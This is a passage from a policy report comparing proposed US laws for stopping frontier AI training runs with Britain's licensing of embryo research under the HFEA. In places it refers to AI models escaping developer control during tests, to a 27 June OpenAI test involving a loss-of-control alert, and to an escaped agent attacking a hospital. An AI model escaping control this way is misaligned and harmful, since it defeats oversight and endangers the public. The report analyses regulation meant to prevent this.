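| Start | Main rules within 180 days, company frameworks and audits within a year | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |

### A training run under the FRONTIER Act

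Under the July text of FRONTIER, a company could start training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations without asking anyone. Its obligations would depend on its size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a verification organisation, which could look at unredacted records at any time.

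The verifier, a private firm, would judge whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as mitigation good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The verifier would have to weigh possible medical advances against possible mass deaths on behalf of the whole country, without a figure from Congress for how much risk is too much.

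The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which partly addresses the worry that auditors chosen by companies will be lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The regulator would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

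A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger was too imminent. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

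This is the clearest example so far of a stop-order system that covers training itself. It would also correct much of what went wrong with the export letter to Anthropic in June, because each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The July text makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still restrict a model by citing another reason, such as the diversion of technology to a foreign military.

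A 45-day halt would not necessarily destroy a training run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can resume from the latest one. They would lose time and pay for any idle chips, but they could often use the chips for other work.

How often the Secretary could use the power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the state laws, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present or impending but not the disaster itself, so a model that could plausibly help someone make a biological weapon next year might qualify today. A judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would want evidence that the disaster was close, and under that reading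 the Secretary could hardly ever stop a training run.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test continue shows the difficulty. Its staff had no obvious reason to expect 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company would probably have had to report a loss of control, which the July text counts as a critical safety incident. But an emergency order would have been hard to defend, even though stopping the test was the right decision.

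The coverage rules have two other weaknesses. The size tests require both high revenue and high spending, so a research company that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework, audit and verifier requirements. This is the kind of company most likely to keep a powerful model in-house. An emergency order could still apply to it, but there would be no verifier to report a danger. The regulator can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but has no stated power to lower it. If better methods make smaller runs dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

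The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition had asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government rather than by companies. The signatories also wanted more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

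### A training run under MONITOR and SAFE

MONITOR would give the government a stronger power at a later stage, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current approach. The planned training run would still go ahead, and the model could escape during a test or have its weights stolen before the approval requirement applied.

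A permit requirement could still influence training indirectly, because a company that expected a strict review would have a reason to train more carefully. But the company could also keep the model for its own research and never apply for a permit.

SAFE comes closest to giving a public body the final say over an experiment. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before staff used them and before customers did. The company in the example could still train its model, but it would have to meet government standards before using the model to help develop the next one. An evaluator with an employee's access might also have heard about the 27 June alert, though the formal check might not cover tests run during training, before internal deployment.

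This bill differs from the other two in using government testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for federal testing, pointed out that there are only about five frontier companies. With so few, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The institute also warned against a deadline that lets a company release its model if the government has not finished testing. Under such a rule, an agency with too few staff would let models through because it had not finished testing them in time.

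SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. CAISI could also demand a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The quoted words could mean that the company sets its own limit and CAISI enforces it, or that CAISI can reject the company's figure and demand a lower one. Congress should spell out which it intends, because the second reading would give CAISI the final say over a large part of the company's research.

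Growth in capabilities is also hard to measure. If CAISI capped growth at 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would exceed the cap by one of METR's two measures (1.9) and comply by the other (1.4). An inspector could more easily check compliance with a limit on computing power, but a company that found a more efficient training method could stay under that limit and still improve its models very fast.

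SAFE's biggest problem may be its start date. If Trump signed it in June 2027, most of its provisions would take effect in December 2028. A company that finished a new model every six months would complete three in the meantime. Some delay is reasonable, since CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators whom the companies also want to employ. But the limits on self-improvement would suffer most from the delay, and Congress could put a simple interim rule in the statute. During the delay, the Secretary would have only the emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

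### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

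Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department would then have to ask a judge to block the model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

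The thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble those in FRONTIER, but its procedure favours the company much more. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can issue an order and defend it afterwards, so the model stays off during the dispute. Anthropic's draft lets the company keep the model on until a judge is persuaded to order it off, which could be too late if the danger is imminent.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The speed with which the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic itself in June supports his argument. Still, the legal basis for that action was shaky, and a court may be a better judge of disputed evidence than a department acting in secret. A judge could also issue a temporary order within hours if the statute allowed it. Anthropic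 could have kept the court's role in the draft without the requirement to wait for its decision.

Anthropic said that the draft reflected a policy framework it had promoted since June. After safety advocates objected, the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Neely credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce, which is more useful than a page of voluntary principles. He also warns that a regulated company tends to propose standards it can meet.

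### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei went further than the draft by backing a power to block internal training. He wants legislation to include risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development. In June he had called for mandatory tests covering loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

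The speed limit is the most specific of the five. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. As with the blunt rules that Westover prefers, an inspector would not have to judge whether the model is safe.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much delay the wait would cause. Let w be the length of the wait, and let s be how many times faster the company does research with the new model than with the old one. During the wait the company carries on with the old model, so it gets w/s days' worth of new-model work done in w days. The delay to its next model is therefore

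delay = w − w/s = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model (s) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait causes little delay while models help only a little with research, and more as they take over the work. This is a good property for a safety rule because the danger also grows as models take over.

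The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly two to three months. This is an extrapolation, and the actual delay would depend on how many generations of model the rule covered and whether every company obeyed it.

Other measures might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the disclosures, and then shift much of that power away from making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for that research from 64 to 19 per cent and uses most of the rest to serve customers. A cap on this share would apply continuously, unlike a waiting period, and they roughly estimate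 that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Lifland thinks even this would be far too little, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a general pause. They disagree mostly about how soon researchers can learn to make very capable models safe, and a few months' delay is valuable only if researchers can do something useful with it.

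The waiting rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by building a series of models, each slightly better than the last. Comparing every new model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this, though someone would still have to choose the tests for the comparison.

### Hassabis and a body funded by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that the industry would fund. Industry funding would help it hire staff, since frontier companies can pay salaries that government departments cannot match. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a similar body in American finance. Brokers fund it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

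A regulator can be funded by industry without being controlled by it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, and they cannot withhold those fees when they dislike a decision. An AI body could work the same way if payments were compulsory and the government appointed its leaders. If the companies could choose the leaders, set the budget or leave, the body would be little more independent than an auditor they had hired. Even with secure funding, it would need a public agency above it to make its stop orders binding and to answer for them.

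### The Commerce Department and the Atomic Energy Commission

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. In 2025 Trump told the department to set up a programme to help American companies sell AI systems abroad. The Commerce Secretary would have to help sell American AI abroad and also decide whether an American model was too dangerous to train.

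The United States has tried this combination before. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging a nuclear power industry and for protecting the public from its hazards. The commission's researchers later found that an accident at one of the larger new reactors could be far worse than the commission had estimated in 1957. In 1965 the commission decided not to publish their work, and the public learnt of it only in 1973. At hearings in the early 1970s, scientists from the commission's laboratories testified that they doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as promised.

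Congress broke up the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

The AEC failed partly because of a problem with evidence. It had staff who knew about the dangers and the legal power to act, but bad news about reactors also hurt its own programme. A Commerce Secretary with a report on a dangerous training run would face the same conflict, and FRONTIER does little to reduce it. The July text creates an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and license the verifiers, but the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary and issues the emergency orders.

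Commerce's order against Anthropic in June is some evidence against the concern that a department devoted to promoting AI would regulate it leniently, but it is only one episode, and the motives for it are disputed. The danger from a promotional agency may also be inconsistency as much as leniency, since it could be hard on a company that had lost favour and easy on one whose exports the Secretary was promoting.

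The NRC inherited many of the AEC's staff in the break-up. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. In later decades, critics complained instead that the NRC was so cautious that it held back a useful technology. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

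Separating regulation from promotion of the industry still seems better than combining them, because each side then has to make its case in the open. Congress could act before a new agency opens by starting the regulator inside Commerce, where CAISI already has some of the expertise, and setting a date for moving it out. Another bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That department has no industry to promote, but it has less experience than Commerce in testing frontier models.

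### Free speech

Any of these laws would face a challenge in court, and a company would probably begin with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts have treated computer code as expression since at least 2000, but they have also let the government regulate what code does. In 2001, for example, a New York appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, to treat its output as protected speech.

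Release permits carry the greatest legal risk, because courts are very suspicious of any requirement to get permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. If judges applied that rule to AI models, Anthropic's draft would fit it best, since the government has to persuade a judge first. FRONTIER's orders are short and the Secretary bears the burden of proof, which would help, but the company has to ask for the hearing. MONITOR's permits would be the hardest to defend, particularly if the government used them to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

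The free-speech argument is much weaker against control of a training run. A company that runs a computation in its own data centre is not yet communicating with anyone. It could argue that building a model is a step towards speech, as buying a printing press is, but a rule about containing agents or protecting weights has nothing to do with the ideas a model might express. A law aimed at dangerous experiments may therefore be easier to defend in court than one aimed at releases, although most of the political effort has gone into regulating releases.

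AI companies could also challenge disclosure rules under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and other contested terms. A requirement to describe safety tests would be easier to defend because it is more factual, and confidential reports to a regulator would be easier to defend than published ones.

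### Delegation and the power to remove regulators

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law only if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is usually easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a broad scheme for subsidising telephone and internet service. But the Court has become stricter about agencies that claim large powers from vague wording. A power to limit the growth of AI capabilities would affect one of the country's largest industries, so Congress should grant it in plain words and say what the limits are for.

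The 2025 case is also relevant to private verifiers and to an industry-funded body. The Court allowed a private company to help run the subsidy scheme because the government agency kept the final decision. FRONTIER is similar, because a verifier can refer a danger to the Secretary but cannot issue an order. A law that let a private body halt a competitor's training run on its own authority would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

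The president's power to dismiss officials is a greater obstacle to an independent regulator. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. Many agencies relied on that ruling for their independence. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these faults, and she sued.

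*Trump v. Slaughter* put the 1935 rule itself in question. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, and at the hearing in December 2025 most of the justices seemed sympathetic to the president. Trump had also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, in June 2025. Hanson's post formally had the same kind of protection, so the NRC, which Congress created to be more independent than the AEC, was also vulnerable to dismissals by the president.

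The three bills do not depend on the 1935 rule, because the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, like any other cabinet member, at will. Voters can therefore hold the president responsible for what the Secretary does. But a president who wanted a training run to continue, perhaps because a supporter owned the company, could replace a Secretary who tried to stop it.

Congress has other ways to make interference harder. It could require the regulator's technical staff to publish their findings before the Secretary decides, and require the Secretary to give written reasons for rejecting them. It could also require the Secretary to act when the staff make certain findings, and let states or injured people sue if the Secretary doesn't. FRONTIER's reports to Congress help, but they cover only orders that the Secretary issues, so a decision not to stop a run would leave no such record.

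### The economic case against approval

Some opponents of approval rules accept that AI is dangerous but think permits would do more harm than good. Complying with a rule has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and secure offices for evaluators, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would add 5 per cent to the costs of a company spending $1 billion a year on AI, but only 0.5 per cent to those of one spending $10 billion. The larger company might welcome the rule. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, when it was the clear leader.

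Permits also give officials something to trade. Castro's worry about companies competing on "regulatory positioning" is serious, because a large company can hire former officials and offer to help write the tests. This can begin early, as the draft that Anthropic gave to Congress shows.

Size thresholds answer part of this objection. FRONTIER exempts nearly all AI companies, and its heaviest duties apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A company just below a threshold might limit its growth to avoid crossing it. But training a frontier model already costs so much that the permit is unlikely to be what keeps a start-up out. The government could also remove much of the fixed cost by paying for the evaluators, as SAFE's use of its own staff suggests.

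Developers who publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint. They often have less money than the leading companies, so a strict release permit could stop them altogether, and researchers and small businesses depend on their work. But an order issued after publication is useless, because anyone may have copied the weights. If a published model could cause mass deaths, only advance approval works. The best answer is probably to keep the threshold high and the tests specific, so that most open models pass quickly or never need to apply.

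Even when delay hurts no competitor, it postpones a model's benefits. A model that waits three months for approval may reach a laboratory looking for a new drug three months late. FRONTIER would delay nothing unless the Secretary issued an order, while MONITOR would hold up every release it covered. SAFE would let CAISI slow research on purpose, so objecting to the delay alone is not enough. Opponents have to argue that the extra time would not make people safer, or that the benefits lost would outweigh the safety gained.

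A rule confined to frontier models would also let most science continue. A biologist could keep using last year's model while officials examined the new one. She would go without the new model's improvements for a few months, which may matter a lot in some fields and negligibly in others.

A harder argument to answer is that American rules do not bind Chinese companies, which might catch up while American ones waited. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the answers of American models and could steal American methods and weights. That is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but it would be less true if they began to lead, and nobody knows how much of their progress depends on American work. If the American lead is still many months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would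 use up a small part of it. The years of delay that Lifland wants would use up all of it, and he accepts that they would need an agreement with China.

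## The British authority that licenses human embryo research

Britain has licensed experiments on human embryos, one project at a time, since 1991, whereas no country yet licenses AI training runs. A scientist in Britain who wants to use a human embryo in research needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a public body that also regulates fertility clinics. Going ahead without one is a crime, so the HFEA has the final say over each experiment.

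### The Warnock report

The HFEA grew out of public unease about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in Britain in July 1978. Laboratories could now keep human embryos alive in a dish, and no law covered them. In 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, a speaker in the House of Lords later explained that the government did so because people had come to believe that the issues were "wider than those of medical ethics" and that society as a whole should examine them.

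The committee's sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report, recommended by a majority that embryo research be allowed under licence. The majority thought an embryo deserved some legal protection, but less than a child. Three members opposed all such research and four others opposed creating embryos for it, so only nine backed all the report's recommendations on embryo research.

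Members of Warnock's committee agreed much more about who should be in control. Even the three who opposed research wanted a statutory licensing body to supervise the handling of embryos for treatment. Research institutions had their own ethics committees, but Warnock's committee considered local approval necessary but not sufficient. It wanted an authority independent of government, health authorities and research institutions, whose main purpose would be to protect the public. The committee called this by far its most urgent recommendation, because none of the others could have any practical effect without it.

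Parliament took six years to act. In the meantime, two professional bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985. The same year, MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists could see that without a licensing law, their research might be banned. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue, and the HFEA began issuing licences in August 1991. The UK Government later described the 1990 Act as an attempt to find common ground in a framework "broadly acceptable to society".

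### What Parliament decides and what the authority decides

The Act sets some limits that the HFEA cannot relax. No licence can allow anyone to put a human embryo in an animal, or to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of an embryo's individual development. The Act treats it as appearing no later than 14 days after the process of creating the embryo began, not counting time in the freezer. A scientist who breaks this limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

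Warnock's committee admitted that it could not derive the limit from biology, because development is continuous and no stage matters more than another. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and the British Medical Association had suggested 14. Others argued that an embryo's treatment did not matter until it might feel pain, which would have allowed at least three weeks. The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak appears at about day 15, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. It also wanted a precise figure to calm public anxiety, and this may have been the better reason, since scientists, inspectors and courts can all apply a limit counted in days.

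Within these limits, the HFEA decides individual cases by applying the tests in Schedule 2 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*.

| Parliament has fixed | The HFEA decides for each project |
|---|---|
| Nobody may keep an embryo beyond 14 days | Whether the laboratory's procedures will ensure this |
| Research must serve one of a list of purposes | Whether the project serves one of them |
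| The use of embryos must be necessary | Whether animals or cell lines would do instead |
| A licence covers one project for up to three years | How long the licence lasts and what extra conditions apply |

This division protects the public, and it also protects the HFEA from lobbying, because a scientist who wants to grow embryos past 14 days has to persuade Parliament. Warnock's committee wanted Parliament to settle the most divisive questions, such as whether scientists could create embryos for research, even though its own members disagreed on the answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, private verifiers would decide how much catastrophic risk a model's benefits could justify, which is much more like setting the 14-day limit than judging one laboratory.

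Parliament can also change a legal limit while leaving individual cases to the HFEA. The Act bars anyone from placing a genetically altered embryo in a woman, but it lets ministers make exceptions, with Parliament's approval, to prevent mothers from passing serious mitochondrial disease to their children. Both houses approved an exception in 2015, and the HFEA now decides which clinics and patients may use it.

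### From application to licence

A scientist must first show that the project has a lawful purpose. The Act lists eight, including treating serious disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception and increasing knowledge about how embryos develop. The last of these is broad enough to cover almost any serious embryology project. The stricter test is necessity. The HFEA cannot grant a licence unless it is satisfied that the research needs human embryos. Under a similar rule for AI, a company would have to show that it could not answer its question with a weaker model or a better-isolated test.

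According to HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*, the scientist next gets approval from an independent research ethics committee, names one person responsible for keeping to the law, and pays a fee of £500 to £750. Under HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024), the authority will not normally consider an application until it has all the required information.

Outside scientists then review the application. The HFEA asks them whether the project falls within the law, whether it needs human embryos, and whether it needs as many as requested. If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory. The Licence Committee then decides, using the application, the reviews and the inspection report. Unlike METR when it assessed Mythos 5.1, the committee has substantial evidence that the applicant did not write.

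The HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022) require the laboratory to give donors someone to talk to who is not directly involved in their fertility treatment, and forbid it to use embryos obtained for one project in another. Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, examine the records and watch the work. The HFEA can revoke a licence if the scientist gave it misleading information. If it reasonably suspects that it has grounds to revoke, it can suspend the licence at once for up to three months, and can then extend the suspension. The HFEA therefore has the power to issue both permits and stop orders, and does not have to wait three years to correct a mistaken approval.

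A scientist facing refusal can object at several stages. The HFEA must first give notice of its proposed decision, with reasons, and the applicant then has 28 days to ask to respond in person or in writing. After a refusal, an appeals committee will reconsider the case on request and make a fresh decision. The applicant can then appeal to the High Court, but only on a point of law. Someone who objects to a granted licence has no equivalent right under the Act and would have to ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. The lack of such a right would matter more in AI, where the people most exposed to a dangerous experiment have no connection to the company running it.

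### Who sits on the authority

The law ensures that some of the authority's members understand the work, but it keeps scientists and doctors in a minority. The chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. People with such backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. If there were 12 other members, for example, that would mean four or five.

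The health secretary appoints every member for up to three years at a time and can reappoint them. The Act allows the health secretary to remove a member who misses meetings for six months or is unable or unfit to serve, but it does not list an unpopular decision as a ground for removal. The health secretary could still decline to reappoint someone. A member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally stay out of the decision, which is void if they take part.

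According to the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the authority is a public body sponsored by the Department of Health and Social Care. It sends an annual report to the health secretary, who must lay it before Parliament. The HFEA may delegate decisions to its own committees and staff. But Parliament has barred it from contracting out the power to grant, change or revoke licences, so a private company can advise on a licence but not issue one.

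### Genome editing at the Francis Crick Institute

The HFEA's best-known research decision illustrates the procedure. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, was seeking to renew the licence for a project begun in 2005 and extend it to genome editing. She wanted to use CRISPR/Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable particular genes in early embryos and learn what those genes do. Genome editing worried people because a child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations, but the Act already prohibited placing such an embryo in a woman.

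The HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) and the accompanying inspection report record that inspectors visited on 20 October 2015 and found one major problem, Niakan's lack of ethics approval for the new work. The ethics committee had advised her to wait for the HFEA's licence, while the HFEA expected ethics approval to come first. After several discussions, the ethics committee agreed to consider her application, but it had not decided by the time the HFEA did.

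One of the two peer reviewers could not support the research, doubting that Niakan would get enough normal embryos at the right stage. There was some reason for concern, since over three years her laboratory had received 736 embryos and thawed 367, of which only 118 were good enough to use. HFEA staff replied that the doubt was about feasibility and did not affect whether the research was necessary or desirable. The committee agreed, though the two questions are hard to separate, because a project that fails for lack of good embryos uses up the embryos it did get for nothing. Niakan's plan partly met the objection, as she would work in stages, with an estimate of the embryos needed for each, and go on to the next only if the results justified it.

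The other reviewer suggested a technique that reduces a gene's activity without cutting the DNA, but the committee thought CRISPR/Cas9 was more likely to work. It also found that the research needed human embryos, because some of the genes under study are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage and stem cells cannot reproduce everything an embryo does.

Four members made the decision on 14 January 2016: Bishop Lee Rayfield, Kate Brian, Anita Bharucha and the chair, the geneticist Andy Greenfield. A lawyer advised them that they could adjourn, or approve the application with an extra condition. They renewed the licence for three years, on condition that none of the new work began until an ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had acknowledged evidence of that approval. They also asked to see the project's annual data and required any later application to come back to their committee.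 Greenfield signed the minutes two weeks later, and the HFEA published them with the inspection report.

The decision came 86 days after the inspection. James Lawford Davies, a lawyer quoted by the Science Media Centre, said the system had let the research proceed "promptly and without undue delay". According to BioNews' *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos*, the licence put Niakan's team on course to be the first outside China to edit human embryos. In 2017 the team reported that the gene OCT4 plays a different role in human embryos than in mouse embryos. This supports the committee's view that studying mice would not have been enough.

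Two features of this decision would be useful in AI. First, anyone can read that a reviewer opposed the project and why the committee went ahead. The Commerce Department, by contrast, has never published the assessment behind its order against Anthropic. Second, the committee approved the project without approving every step at once. An AI regulator could similarly let a company start pretraining but forbid it to give the model tools until inspectors had tested how well the test environment was isolated.

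### Delay, cost and closeness to the field

The HFEA aims to process most complete applications within four months, and its Licence Committee considers them every other month. Ethics approval takes extra time. A six-month wait could be a serious loss for a young scientist on a short contract.

The money is a smaller burden. In 2005 the government told Parliament that an average of 12 research licences were in operation in a year and that regulating them all cost £70,000, or about £6,000 each (Hansard, 2005). The present fee would cover at most an eighth of that £6,000, even before inflation. Most of the HFEA's income comes from fees on fertility treatment, so patients help to pay for the supervision of research. If each of those 12 licences ran for three years, the HFEA would have had only about four to grant or renew each year.

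Critics have also said that the law falls behind the science. A member of a House of Commons committee that reviewed the Act wrote in Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws* that both the Act and the HFEA were struggling with advances in technology, although the foundations were sound. The definition of an embryo has caused particular trouble. In 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made by cloning, because its drafters had assumed that every embryo came from fertilisation. Parliament rushed through a ban on reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and these largely fall outside the HFEA's control. Compute thresholds for AI could also become outdated as the technology changes.

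Ministers have tried more than once to get rid of the HFEA as a separate body. The Department of Health's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) would have merged it into a larger regulator, even though the government thought the Act had worked well. Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the authority has survived proposals to abolish or merge it.

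The charge that the HFEA is too close to the field is partly fair. Its staff advise applicants on how to meet the committee's requirements before they apply, the peer reviewers are fellow scientists, and a geneticist chaired the committee that approved genome editing. The rule requiring a lay chair applies only to the authority as a whole. But advising applicants also reduces the number of badly prepared applications, and in the Crick case the most serious objection came from a scientist. The HFEA's closeness to scientists is irrelevant to people who believe that embryo research is always wrong, because Parliament rejected their view before the authority existed.

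### The argument over 14 days

For its first 25 years, the 14-day limit barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and the limit began to prevent experiments that scientists wanted to do. They want to study the two weeks after the limit, when organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail.

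In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, concluded that there was a strong case for raising the 14-day limit to 30 days under strict conditions. It would allow longer experiments only case by case and where the science justified them, according to Gènéthique's *Royaume-Uni : le Nuffield Council on Bioethics favorable à la recherche sur l’embryon* (2026). The council had worked on a UK-wide public dialogue about the rule, which Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes. Marsden (2026), in *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research*, reports growing calls for the change but says ethical considerations remain. The Christian Institute, which campaigns against embryo research, called the proposal "a moral outrage".

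The HFEA supported a 28-day limit in 2024, but it can only advise Parliament, which would have to amend the Act. A regulator that could extend its own powers would be much harder to trust. The proposal would still change the division of labour, since a case-by-case test between day 14 and day 30 would leave more to judgement than a fixed limit does.

The three members of Warnock's committee who opposed all research predicted in 1984 that pressure from scientists would erode any time limit. Scientists have since pressed for change, but the limit has stayed in law for more than 35 years. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a legislature to set firm limits on AI, although for most of that time nobody was able to break the embryo limit. Parliament also had the advantage of acting early, whereas legislators who wanted to cap recursive self-improvement in AI would be restricting something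 that companies already do and value.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The HFEA can study each project closely because it oversees so few. There are also few frontier AI companies, but each runs a huge number of experiments. An AI regulator could license each large training run, but it would have to license smaller tests as a whole programme and rely on inspections and alerts. Its applicants would also be much more powerful than the HFEA's. A university laboratory that loses four months can do little to pressure the HFEA, whereas an AI company with billions of dollars committed to data centres could take its case to the president.

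Embryo research is also slow. A project follows a written plan for years, so a four-month wait does not make the evidence out of date. An AI company that finished a new model every six months would spend most of that time waiting, and the model might change during training, as OpenAI's agents did.

Inspectors of embryo research can see what they are regulating. Embryos come from named clinics with written consent, and each one in Niakan's project had its own label, so an inspector could compare the contents of a freezer with the records. Unlike an embryo, a model's weights can be copied, so a thief can take them and leave the originals in place. An inspector who looked at the weights would also learn almost nothing about what the model could do. The data centres needed for a large training run are easier to find, so a licence for the run would be easier to enforce than one for the tests that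 follow.

The most important difference between embryo research and AI experiments is how far the harm from a mistake could spread. If the HFEA wrongly approved a project, a laboratory would use some embryos it should not have. Many people would consider that a grave wrong, but it would not spread, and the HFEA could correct its approach in the next case. Britain could also regulate embryo research alone. Warnock's committee deliberately limited its proposals to the United Kingdom and thought an international approach could wait until individual countries had formed their own views. A foreign laboratory that keeps an embryo for 20 days does not endanger anyone in Britain, but an AI agent that escaped from a test abroad could attack a British hospital the same day.

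## American review of dangerous biology experiments

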